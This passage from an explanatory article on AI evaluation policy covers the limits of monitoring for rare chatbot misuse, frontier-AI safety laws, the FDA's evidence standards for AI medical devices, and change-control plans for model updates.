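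Finding no cases is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose one user in ten million would use a chatbot in a serious attempt to make a weapon, that investigators detect half of these attempts, and that a single missed one could be catastrophic. With 20 million users, investigators should expect to detect one attempt, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that they would detect none.

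Monitoring is more useful for common problems that a company can correct, such as a chatbot that often fails to recommend urgent care. It doesn't work for copies of a model on other people's computers, because the developer never sees conversations with those copies. Like releasing first, monitoring therefore offers the least protection when a developer publishes a model's weights.

### What the law asks for

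California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. According to Anthropic, they require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing those risks. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

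A duty to publish a framework makes a company explain how it judges risk. That duty alone does not require a human study, or a new one after each update. The public can see more clearly what the company relied on, but the evidence may still come from tests of an older model. Incident reporting helps with monitoring, but it provides information only after something has gone wrong.

These rules also leave out much of what human studies measure. In Anthropic's framework for complying with them, catastrophic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives thousands of patients slightly worse advice might do as much harm in total without causing such an incident.

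### How medical devices compare

Medicine has a stronger tradition of testing on people, but medical regulators also allow many AI products onto the market without such evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

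| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found reports of randomized trials for six. About 77% of the devices were for radiology, where many products help doctors read scans. Researchers can test the accuracy of such products on stored images, so a missing trial is less worrying for some devices than for a chatbot that advises patients directly. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions or patients live longer.

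Rapid updates can't be the main reason for the lack of trials. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (2023) looked at 69 AI devices for detecting or diagnosing disease and found only eight products that manufacturers had improved and resubmitted. Abulibdeh and colleagues instead blame poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and the FDA's usual route to clearance. Developers of AI models would face similar incentives even if they released new models less often, so faster methods alone may not lead to more human studies.

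Of the 691 devices in the earlier count, 668 were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it studied had no reported clinical testing and relied on similarity to earlier devices. The earlier device may itself have been cleared because it resembled another, so a product can be many small changes removed from the last one tested on patients. AI developers run the same risk when they judge each new model by its similarity to the previous one.

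The FDA has a separate procedure for updates, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

A regulator could adapt this idea for a chatbot that tells people whether to see a doctor. The plan might allow the company to replace the model if the new version passed automated tests and 200 people using it chose the right course of action about as often as 200 people using the old one. Extending the chatbot to children would require a new application. The company would know before each update how much human evidence it needed, and could have the tasks and recruitment ready.

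The plan would still depend on the quality of its tests. In the Oxford trial, scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with a model, so an update could pass a plan based only on exam questions and still make users worse off. Small human studies can miss a decline too. With two groups of 200, if about half of each group choose correctly, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 10 percentage points. Several updates could each make the chatbot a few points worse without any test detecting it. The plan should therefore also require the company to compare new versions with the one regulators first approved.
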